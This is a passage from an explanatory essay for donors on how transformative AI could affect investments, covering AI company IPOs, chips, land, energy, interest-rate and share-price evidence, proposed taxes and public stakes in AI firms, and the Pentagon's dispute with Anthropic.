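Between 1966 and 2012, shares earned a higher return than safe assets, and *Drifting apart* attributes about a third of this extra return, the equity premium, to compensation for displacement risk. But the price of the risk is not precisely estimated, and a premium that compensated shareholders for the arrival of computers might not be enough for AI. Gârleanu and Panageas (2022), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, also find that more disruption makes the shares of existing listed companies riskier. They model the financial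 industry as a costly way for investors to share that risk.

Older companies can slowly shrink as a share of the stock market even while they remain successful. Jovanovic found that companies from before 1935 lost 2.2% of their share each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4% a year after 1974. Their share would halve in about 31 years at the earlier rate and about 20 years at the later one.

An index fund guarantees that its owners will eventually hold the winning companies, but they have to pay the market price when each company joins the index. For example, after the rocket company SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, funds tracking $5.79 trillion in indexes from the provider MSCI had to buy it within ten trading days, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). The research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half the value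 implied by its offer price.

### Shares in AI companies

A donor who fears displacement could buy shares in AI developers, though until recently most people could not buy shares in the specialist ones. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) completed the sale of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so the offering was roughly 6% of the company. In May, private investors had bought in at a valuation of $965 billion, so much of the increase in Anthropic's value went to people who owned shares before the public could buy them.

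Elon Musk's AI company xAI merged with SpaceX before SpaceX's initial public offering, which raised $75 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Investors can now invest in xAI only by also investing in SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. Similarly, they can invest in Google DeepMind only through Alphabet, and in Meta's AI work only along with its social networks.

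OpenAI is still private, and early access to its shares is valuable only if their price keeps rising. The company now expects to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

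#### What would raise or lower their value

AI developers would be worth far more if they could charge for doing a large part of the work that people do now. But competition could pass the benefit on to customers, as it did with computers. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that the best models that anyone can download and run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced systems by a year or less. A company that stopped improving its models would soon be selling something that its customers could run on their own computers.

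Staying ahead is expensive for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of its revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience as it burns billions of dollars. People who bought at $83 paid about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue, so they could be disappointed even if Anthropic grows a great deal.

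There is some historical evidence both for buying the newcomers and for avoiding them. Jovanovic found that American companies that went public between 1918 and 1934, while electricity and cars were spreading, did much better in the long run than companies that listed just before or after. By 1998, those that listed in the 1920s were worth nearly $1.5 trillion, despite the crash of 1929 and the Depression. But the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi observe that the share prices of innovative companies usually surge during a technological revolution and then fall.

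In June 2000, Jovanovic predicted that the surviving internet companies would more than make up for the failures. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, had peaked three months earlier and took about fifteen years to return to that level. A university endowment can wait that long, but a donor who wants to fund work during a short transition would need the money sooner.

#### Profits without control

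Shares in an AI developer usually give a donor a financial stake but much less say in how the company is run. Anthropic is unusually explicit in separating economic rights from votes. Besides the classes already described, it has Class N stock, which carries economic rights but almost no votes and belongs mainly to business partners. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes on a few matters and no economic rights.

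Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody can outvote Anthropic's seven co-founders. Even someone who bought every Class A share would have less than half of the general vote, and the trust would still choose most of the board. SpaceX's founder also kept control after the company's share sale, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026).

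Shareholders' right to profits is also limited. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. It could therefore choose a safer course that earns less. An altruistic shareholder might welcome that decision and still end up with less to give away.

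The lack of voting rights matters little to a donor whose only goal is to have more money if AI developers succeed, which is one form of mission hedging.

### Computing hardware

Chips become obsolete quickly, which is a problem for savers even though chips seem to be the most direct way to own the machines that replace labour. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about 3-fold on another, as well as a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold for the price of using language models at a given level of performance.

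The price of AI can fall 13-fold without the value of a chip falling as much. Suppose a chip earns $100 a day by doing 1,000 tasks at 10 cents each, and the price of a task then falls to about 0.77 cents. If better software lets the same chip do 13,000 tasks a day, it still earns $100. If the whole improvement comes from newer chips, the old one still does 1,000 tasks and earns $7.69, which might not pay for its electricity.

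In practice, software and hardware are both improving. Epoch AI's figures suggest that old chips are falling behind faster than their calculation speed alone would imply. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, but its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter when an AI system works through a long task.

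If the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, someone who owned 1% of it and bought no more would own about 0.38% after one year and less than 0.06% after three. The chips would also lose resale value. At the 30% annual loss that Trammell and Patel cite, a chip would be worth about 17% of its original price after five years.

Scarcity could keep old chips profitable for longer. As of November 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If software improved so quickly that each chip could do much more valuable work, as in some of Restrepo's scenarios, an old chip might even earn its owner more than it did when new. But high earnings also encourage manufacturers to build more chips, and an owner has to recover the purchase price before that new supply arrives.

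Few donors will own chips directly. They are more likely to own shares in companies that rent out computing power or in companies that design chips. When better chips appear, the rental companies have to replace their old ones, which gives the designers repeat customers.

### Land and energy

People cannot make much more land, as they can chips or companies, so landowners avoid the kind of dilution that shareholders suffer. If rents grow as fast as the world economy and interest rates stay steady, land prices grow at the same pace, and a landowner can spend all the rent each year and still own the same fraction of the world's wealth.

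Rents might not keep up, though, and natural resources already earn only a small part of world income. Much urban land is expensive because people want to live near well-paid jobs, so it could lose value if AI did those jobs. Farmland could lose value if AI raised crop yields faster than demand for food grew. But sites with minerals or a good electricity supply could gain value as robots and data centres multiplied.

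Higher interest rates reduce the value of land, as they do the value of shares. With a 7% required return and rent that grows 2% a year, land that will earn $4 next year is worth $80. If the required return rises to 15% and rent growth stays at 2%, the land is worth $31. Land is a good hedge against a transition in which space and materials become the bottleneck, but a poor one if interest rates jump while machines, people or software remain scarcer than land.

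Energy is more likely to be a bottleneck soon. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that a typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. With so much money tied up in equipment, an operator would rather pay double for electricity than leave the servers idle, so anyone able to supply power during a shortage could charge a great deal for it.

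Unlike land, power stations can be built by competitors, and AI might help them do it faster and more cheaply. Someone who buys a power company to profit from the AI boom is betting that the power shortage will last longer than the market expects.

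## What do interest rates and share prices say about the transition?

If investors expected a transition soon, many would already be saving, borrowing and trading differently, which would affect today's prices. Government bonds are the simplest to examine because their payments do not depend on which companies build AI.

### Why a boom and a catastrophe should both raise interest rates

Economists often explain the real interest rate with this equation, known as the Ramsey rule:

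r = δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate on a safe loan, and g is the annual growth of consumption per person. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they become richer. It plays the same role for savers in general as η did in the formula for donors' spending. δ is the rate at which people discount the future, including the annual chance of a catastrophe that leaves nobody to use the savings.

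People who expect to be much richer later want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less or borrow more. People who expect to be dead by then also have less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) starts with δ = 1%, θ = 1 and g = 1%, which gives a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 1% but people saw a 5% chance of extinction each year, δ would be 6% and the rate would be 7%.

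Those calculations treat 30% growth as certain. If investors think it is only possible, the effect is much smaller. The table extends the example to a ten-year bond, assuming either that extinction could come during those ten years or that a boom with 30% growth could start immediately.

| Chance of the event | Ten-year real rate, extinction | Ten-year real rate, boom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
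| 10% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| 100% | nobody would lend | 31% |

A 10% chance of a boom raises the real interest rate by only one percentage point, from 2% to 3%, although the probability-weighted average of 2% without a boom and 31% with one is nearly 5%. Lenders care more about being repaid if there is no boom, because they will need the money more then. A real rate of 3% is therefore strong evidence that investors don't expect an imminent boom, but weak evidence that they have ruled one out.

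Under some conditions, a boom would not raise rates at all. In one that Chow and colleagues mention, AI creates new goods so attractive that people still value extra money highly after they become rich. In another, people care only about how much they consume relative to everyone else. Uncertainty about growth pushes rates down, because people save more when they might end up poorer. Extinction risk still raises rates in all these cases.

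### Does the rule fit the evidence?

Earlier studies had found a weak link between growth and real interest rates, or none. Chow and colleagues blamed poor measurement, because most of those studies estimated expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation. They instead used the yields on inflation-linked bonds, which measure real rates almost directly. For a larger sample, they took ordinary bond yields and subtracted professional inflation forecasts from a survey covering 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk.

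When forecasters raised their prediction of a country's long-run growth by one percentage point, its real interest rate tended to rise by about half a point. If the same relationship held for transformative AI, a jump in expected growth from 1% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. Chow and colleagues planned to use news about patents to show that higher growth expectations cause rates to rise, but had not finished that part of the November 2023 draft.

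For catastrophe, the paper relies on other researchers' studies of life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment led them to expect longer lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. They are weaker evidence about extinction, since a person who expects to die early may still save for their children.

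In the original version of the argument, posted in January 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Using their data on rates and later growth, they calculated that this rate implied growth of 2.6% a year for the next decade, but warned that the calculation took the numbers "far too seriously".

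According to an interview that the economist Sumner excerpted, Halperin still thought in 2026 that investors did not expect a rapid acceleration in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty. Halperin considered such an acceleration quite possible in the longer run if machines came close to fully replacing human labour.

### Where rates stand in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen a lot since the original post. In early December, ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded 2.95% above inflation (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). At that yield, a promise of $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, costs about $75, down from about $85 at the end of 2022.

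With the values of δ and θ used above, 2.95% corresponds to quite ordinary growth of about 2% a year. It is also close to the 3% in the table for a 10% chance of a boom or extinction within the decade. Choosing between these readings would require knowing why rates rose.

The neutral rate is the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates of this rate for the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tried to find out whether any of these three kinds of news accounts for the rise. They added up the changes in the estimated rate in the days around 52 pieces of news about the government's budget, 26 dates on which companies released AI models, and the central bank's policy meetings.

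Budget news accounted for about 20% of the rise, and the paper says even this is probably too high. Around the AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. They also fell slightly around the central bank's meetings. The paper calls the rise a puzzle. The timing of the rise also counts against AI as the main cause, because most of it came between 2021 and 2023, and few investors paid much attention to AI before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But the method can miss gradual changes in beliefs between releases, and the data end in September 2025.

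Real rates have risen further since then. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the increase in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 came mostly from real yields. According to three models, expectations about future short-term rates were the main reason for much of the year's rise (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). In late November, investors expected the American and European central banks to raise rates in December, and oil prices were rising (Morningstar, *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise*, 2026).

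AI also affects interest rates in a more ordinary way, because companies need money to build data centres. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that this spending pushes rates up, but that weaker investment in housing has offset the effect for now. A rise in rates caused by this spending would be evidence that companies are investing heavily, not that households expect AI to make them rich or kill them.

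Brookings' *What next for r* attributes the long fall in real rates since the 1980s partly to longer lives, which gave people more years of retirement to save for, and partly to low expected productivity growth. Rates can therefore be low because people live longer, even if they also reflect some expectation of an AI boom.

### Bond yields fall when companies release AI models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked more closely at how investors react to AI news. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

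Yields fell around the model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began in the two or three weeks before the release, when some outside testers already had access to the models. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, the Ramsey rule would predict higher yields.

Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Falls as large as the real ones would be unusual by chance for a window of 15 trading days on each side (p = 0.039 after correcting for testing many bonds). The result for the 30-day window was not statistically significant (p = 0.132).

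They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, although the result is no longer statistically significant if certain sets of two or three dates are left out.

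The effect of each release is small compared with ordinary movements in the bond market. In November 2026, for example, the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days (EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026)). The effect may also depend on the type of model. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

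#### What the falling yields might mean

In a simple model where everyone shares in the economy's growth, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme event by about 0.1 points. Such events include extinction and an age of plenty in which money no longer matters. Thirty such releases would lower expected growth by about 1.5 points or the annual chance of an extreme event by about 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider those totals surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, so they discuss other explanations.

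Perhaps investors expect AI to help the economy but not the people who buy government bonds. Bond buyers who expect to lose income while the owners of AI companies get richer will want more safe savings, which will lower yields. Or the gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive and put some of it into government bonds, which would also lower yields.

Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean investors have become less optimistic about growth. They attribute the fall to the possibility that AI will increase tax revenue and so make government debt safer. If they are right, insurance against a US government default should become cheaper after a release. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of this insurance, which counts against the explanation but does not rule it out.

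If the bond buyers are right to fear for their incomes, a donor's fund in safe bonds will earn little while the wealth of AI's owners grows faster. If government debt is becoming safer, the fund is more likely to get its money back.

### Saving for a share of AI's work

The results of two models by the economist Caleb Maresca depend heavily on who receives the income from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI takes over people's work, and each household's share of the new AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. If AI labour is divided in proportion to wealth, the model's one-year interest rate rises to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

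In the model, a rush to save raises interest rates because owning capital brings both its ordinary income and a larger share of AI labour later. If a machine earns 2% a year, for example, and the future share it brings is worth another 10%, its owner would not sell it to make a loan at less than 12%. Households keep accumulating machines even as the ordinary income from each one falls, so the gap between the ordinary return on capital and the interest rate widens.

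Investors were not behaving this way in December 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) put the yield on two-year US government debt at 4.86% before inflation, far below the model's prediction. Investors may not expect AI soon, or they may doubt that wealth will determine who controls it. If a government divided AI labour equally, for example, they would have no reason to compete for it.

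Maresca's later paper reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints part of its abstract. In the paper, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. The gains go to people who own risky assets, and buyers of safe bonds may become poorer despite the boom. If world wealth also grew by 11% a year, a donor who held only safe bonds would lose about 65% of their share of it in ten years.

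Sumner doubts the assumptions about income distribution in models of this kind. That disagreement matters more than the mathematics, because low rates are good evidence against an imminent boom only if most savers would share in it.

### Expensive AI shares may be insurance

Share prices are even harder to interpret than bond yields. Suppose there is no risk and a company's dividends grow as fast as the economy. The share-price formula from the last section then becomes

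P/D = 1 / [δ + (θ − 1)g]

When θ is 1, faster growth does not affect the price, because it raises dividends and interest rates equally. When θ is above 1, faster growth lowers the price. For example, with δ = 1% and θ = 2, a rise in growth from 1% to 5% reduces the price from 50 to about 17 times the dividend. Economists disagree about whether θ is above or below 1, so a rising stock market is not clear evidence that investors expect a boom.

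High share prices for AI companies seem easier to explain, since buyers presumably expect large profits. The companies are betting on large profits too. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, were likely to roughly double that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy if their profits do not grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this work implies that the firms expect high but very uncertain economic growth.

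However, investors might pay a lot for AI shares even if they expected poor average returns. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models the shares as insurance, much like the growth shares in the displacement studies. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50%. Most of the benefit goes to people who own private AI companies. An ordinary household's share of consumption is halved, so it consumes 25% less than before.

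The household cannot buy the private companies, but it can buy listed AI shares. These pay 15% of all dividends initially and 32% after a singularity. Their dividends more than triple, while those of other companies grow by only 20%. The household also receives this money when it is poorer, and in the model an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to it as before.

If the chance of a singularity is 0.5% a year, AI shares cost 15.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 11.1 times theirs. At 1% a year, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3. So even a small perceived risk of displacement could make AI shares twice as expensive as others, relative to their dividends. But if a fifth of singularities caused extinction, AI shares would cost only 20.5 times their dividends, because investors who died could not benefit from the insurance these shares provide against displacement.

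Chen explains in a preface that AI agents generated most of the paper, and lists mistakes in it, including an incorrect proposition in a later part about whether households would try to block AI. The paper's share-price result does not depend on that proposition. The bigger problem is the evidence, since many things besides fear can make AI shares expensive. Andrews and Farboodi found that the share price of Nvidia, the chip designer, mostly moved no differently around AI releases than on other dates. If investors were buying AI shares as insurance, news that AI was closer should probably have raised Nvidia's share price.

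A donor who buys AI shares at such prices is paying for protection that ordinary households also want. The shares may still suit a donor who expects to need money most after a singularity, but their high price does not mean that they will grow faster than the rest of a portfolio.

### Can prices reveal fear of expropriation?

Someone who expects the government to take their savings has less reason to save, which should raise interest rates. But the same person may also fear losing their wages and want to save more, so the two effects on saving can cancel out.

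Suppose savers see a 3% chance each year that someone will void their claims, which adds 3 points to δ. They also expect automation to make their consumption shrink by 2% a year instead of growing by 1%. With θ = 1, this takes 3 points off the interest rate. The two effects cancel, so the rate is still 2%, the same as if savers had neither worry.

Comparing the prices of different assets helps if investors think a government would seize some and leave others. Chow and colleagues note that a government might nationalise a company that developed transformative AI. If investors expected this soon and without compensation, AI shares should be cheap. Buyers who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November 2026 evidently did not think this was likely soon. But investors who plan to sell within a year need not care about a seizure five years away.

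The comparison fails if all claims would become worthless together. If investors start to see a 10% chance that nobody will honour either a $50 bond or a $100 collection of shares, the prices fall to $45 and $90, and the shares still cost twice as much as the bond. Andrews and Farboodi use this unchanged ratio to test whether their results came only from changing fears of a world in which payments are worthless. The ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds changed around the time of AI releases, so those fears cannot be the only cause, but the test cannot measure how large they are.

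The overall level of prices would fall, as in this example, but it would also fall if investors expected extinction or a boom. Insurance against government default does not solve the problem, because the insurance is itself a claim that someone has to honour.

The price of AI shares is ambiguous for a similar reason. Investors could pay less for them because they fear a seizure or because they expect the government to support them. In Chen's model, voiding every share in a fifth of singularities would have the same effect on share prices as extinction in a fifth of them. Prices also fall if households expect the government to tax the owners of AI and distribute the money, since households then have less need for AI shares as insurance.

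Traders also have little reason to correct prices that don't reflect the danger. Suppose a trader is sure that a bond selling for $75 is worth only $50 because there is a one-in-three chance that all claims will become void. Selling the bond leaves the trader with $75 in a bank account, which is another claim that could become void. The trader can gain by spending the money before that happens, or by betting that other investors will become worried and push bond prices down. But the bet never pays if nobody becomes worried until the claims are void.

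Professional investors have another reason to ignore the risk. A fund manager who avoids bonds because of a 5% annual chance of a general default has about a 60% chance of seeing no default in ten years. Meanwhile, clients may leave for rivals who collected the interest. If the default comes, the manager's bonus will probably be worthless too.

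## Would governments and courts still honour the claims?

A share or bond is worth only what its owner can get a court to enforce. Legislators could reduce its value by taxing wealth or spending more heavily. Officials could take over AI companies, or damage them without taking anything. The parties to a contract could rewrite it. A small group could also use AI to seize power, and no court could then stop it from taking what it wanted.

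### What governments would tax instead of wages

Governments in rich countries depend heavily on taxing wages. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), about a third of what an employer spends on a worker goes to tax. If an AI agent does the job instead, the money becomes profit or a capital gain, which governments tax far less.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a fraction of national output:

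(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how much less people work when a tax reduces their take-home pay. If ε were 0.5, for example, a wage tax could raise at most 46% of output with a capital share of 40%, and at most 9.5% with a capital share of 90%. American taxes are currently about 25% of output, and in this example no wage tax could raise that much once the capital share passed 71%.

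As a replacement, Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption before capital, the more obvious choice. A tax on the ordinary return to capital discourages investment, while a constant tax on consumption does not, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also favours consumption taxes during the transition.

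Savers would still pay under a new consumption tax, because it has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax could replace all current US taxes. A $1 million fund would then buy only what $727,000 bought before. Ordinary investors would at least stop paying income tax, but a charity that was already exempt would gain nothing from that change, so it would be worse off unless the new law also exempted its purchases.

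The consumption tax rate could go much higher. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without wages, the best policy is to keep raising the tax and divide the proceeds equally until everyone consumes the same amount. Private savings would then buy their owners almost no extra consumption. They present this as a limiting case because evasion and administrative costs would stop a real government well before that point.

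A one-time tax on existing wealth could have much the same effect, but they set it aside as impractical. Owners could call it expropriation, and investors would not trust a promise never to repeat it. TaxProf Blog carried the objection about trust in response to a California proposal for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth.

In Korinek and Lockwood's analysis, capital becomes the main tax base only later, when AI systems own most of it and use it for purposes that no consumption tax can reach. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. Other plausible assumptions give about 11%. If a government also taxed human savers' capital at 4% a year, a fund would be worth 29% of its untaxed value after thirty years.

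At every stage, the easiest things to tax are those whose supply does not shrink when they are taxed, such as land, radio spectrum and a monopolist's excess profits. A donor who buys land because its supply is fixed is therefore buying the kind of asset economists would most like to tax. Economist Tyler Cowen's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) suggests higher taxes on good homes in good locations for similar reasons.

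Many of the proposals made in 2026 would tax the use of AI, for example by charging for each token, the small unit of text companies use to measure what their models read and write. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* reports the objection, among others, that the price of a token has been falling about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge that starts at 1% of the price would be twice the price a year later. AI companies' shareholders would have good reason to worry about such a law, even if legislators meant it to be mild.

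### Would a wealth tax reach a foundation?

Trammell and Patel, who expect full automation to concentrate wealth without limit, want a steeply progressive global tax on capital. They would also tax large inheritances heavily, and they discuss requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. A consumption tax could equalise what people consume, but they want to spread ownership itself because they think it brings power. They expect redistribution to be politically easier than it is today, as long as democracy lasts, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard.

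Albrecht thinks that workers would end up paying for such a tax. If a tax pushes the after-tax return below what savers require, people save less, capital becomes scarcer, and its pre-tax return rises until saving is worthwhile again. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. International agreement would not prevent this, because savers can spend their money instead of moving it abroad. The economist Tom Holden, whom Cowen quotes, adds that a capital tax in a fully automated economy would permanently reduce the growth rate. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth and would impose it anyway.

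Albrecht's argument is less reassuring for savers than it seems, because the return recovers only after the capital stock shrinks, which could take years. In the meantime, whoever owns a fund when a surprise tax arrives pays the tax. A donor who plans to spend during the transition may not be able to wait that long.

The size of the tax would depend on what voters want from it. Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort if AI made the world as rich as Trammell and Patel imagine, but he also expects that a democracy facing extreme inequality would redistribute on a massive scale and might confiscate the largest fortunes. Past economic upheavals have often led to entirely new taxes. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) lists the early twentieth-century income tax, the mid-century expansion of estate and wealth taxes,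 and the value added taxes that followed.

A tax on rich people would not automatically apply to foundations. But if foundations that spend slowly come to own a growing share of the economy, as Trammell and Patel predict, legislators will have a reason to include them. They could do so without taking money away from charity, by raising the 5% minimum that American foundations must pay out each year. A fund that earned 40% a year and had to give away 40% would stop growing, and the donor could no longer practise patient philanthropy.

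### Public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders published a bill that would make large AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as a one-time tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A board of seven, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and could vote the shares but not sell them. The fund could spend up to 5% of the shares' average market value each year. Sanders estimated that the first annual dividends would be about $1,000 per person.

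Existing shareholders would bear the cost. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets the tax at 50% of all outstanding equity. A donor with $1 million in shares of one of these companies would be left with about $500,000 if the company's total value did not change. Unless the law made an exception for charities, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI would become 13%. Even before such a law passed, investors who saw a 10% chance of it passing should pay about 5% less for the shares.

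Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Even if it passed, companies or their shareholders could challenge it in court, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, so the outcome might depend on whether judges saw the transfer as a tax.

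Public ownership has support well beyond the left. President Donald Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested government ownership to officials before Sanders announced the bill, and OpenAI formally proposed a public wealth fund in April. Amodei has written that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher tax on capital gains, could pay for a universal basic income.

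These proposals would treat savers differently. A public fund that bought shares at the market price would take nothing from existing owners. If a company gave the government a 2% stake for free, its other shareholders would lose about 2% of their claim, though they might get something in return. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

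The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warns in *An End to AI Competition?* that government seats on company boards would create perverse incentives. In another article, it notes that the federal government already has stakes or "golden shares" (shares with special powers) in dozens of companies, and argues that such holdings can protect established companies from competition. If so, public ownership could benefit a donor who holds shares in today's leading AI companies and hurt one who has invested in their challengers.

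### Hurting a company without taking its shares

A government can reduce the value of a claim without taking it from its owner. In 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer told judges that the government typically reserves this label for companies from countries it considers adversaries (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

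The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) noted that a federal court in California had temporarily blocked one of them in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, even though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) describes this second designation as the legal basis for the government's plan to cut all ties with the company.

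Anthropic won in California in August, when the judge found that the designation challenged there was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The government then argued in Washington that this ruling had no bearing on the designation challenged there, because the two were separate actions (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). In September, the appeals court upheld the designation challenged in Washington by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

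The courts were working throughout, and no shareholder lost any shares. Yet Anthropic had told the judges that the label was likely to affect its revenue and its investors (So, 2026, *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*). A foundation that owned Anthropic stock would have suffered the same loss as a hedge fund, since an exemption for charities does not protect them when the government acts against the company itself.

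The loss was probably modest. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November with the label still in force, though investors might have paid more without it. But the case began with a disagreement over contract terms, when the military could still turn to other suppliers. If one company had a system that the military considered decisive, officials would have a stronger motive to control it, and shareholders might be arguing in court over compensation while the transition went ahead.

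### What OpenAI's charity gave up

Under the 2019 contracts, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and was due everything above the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

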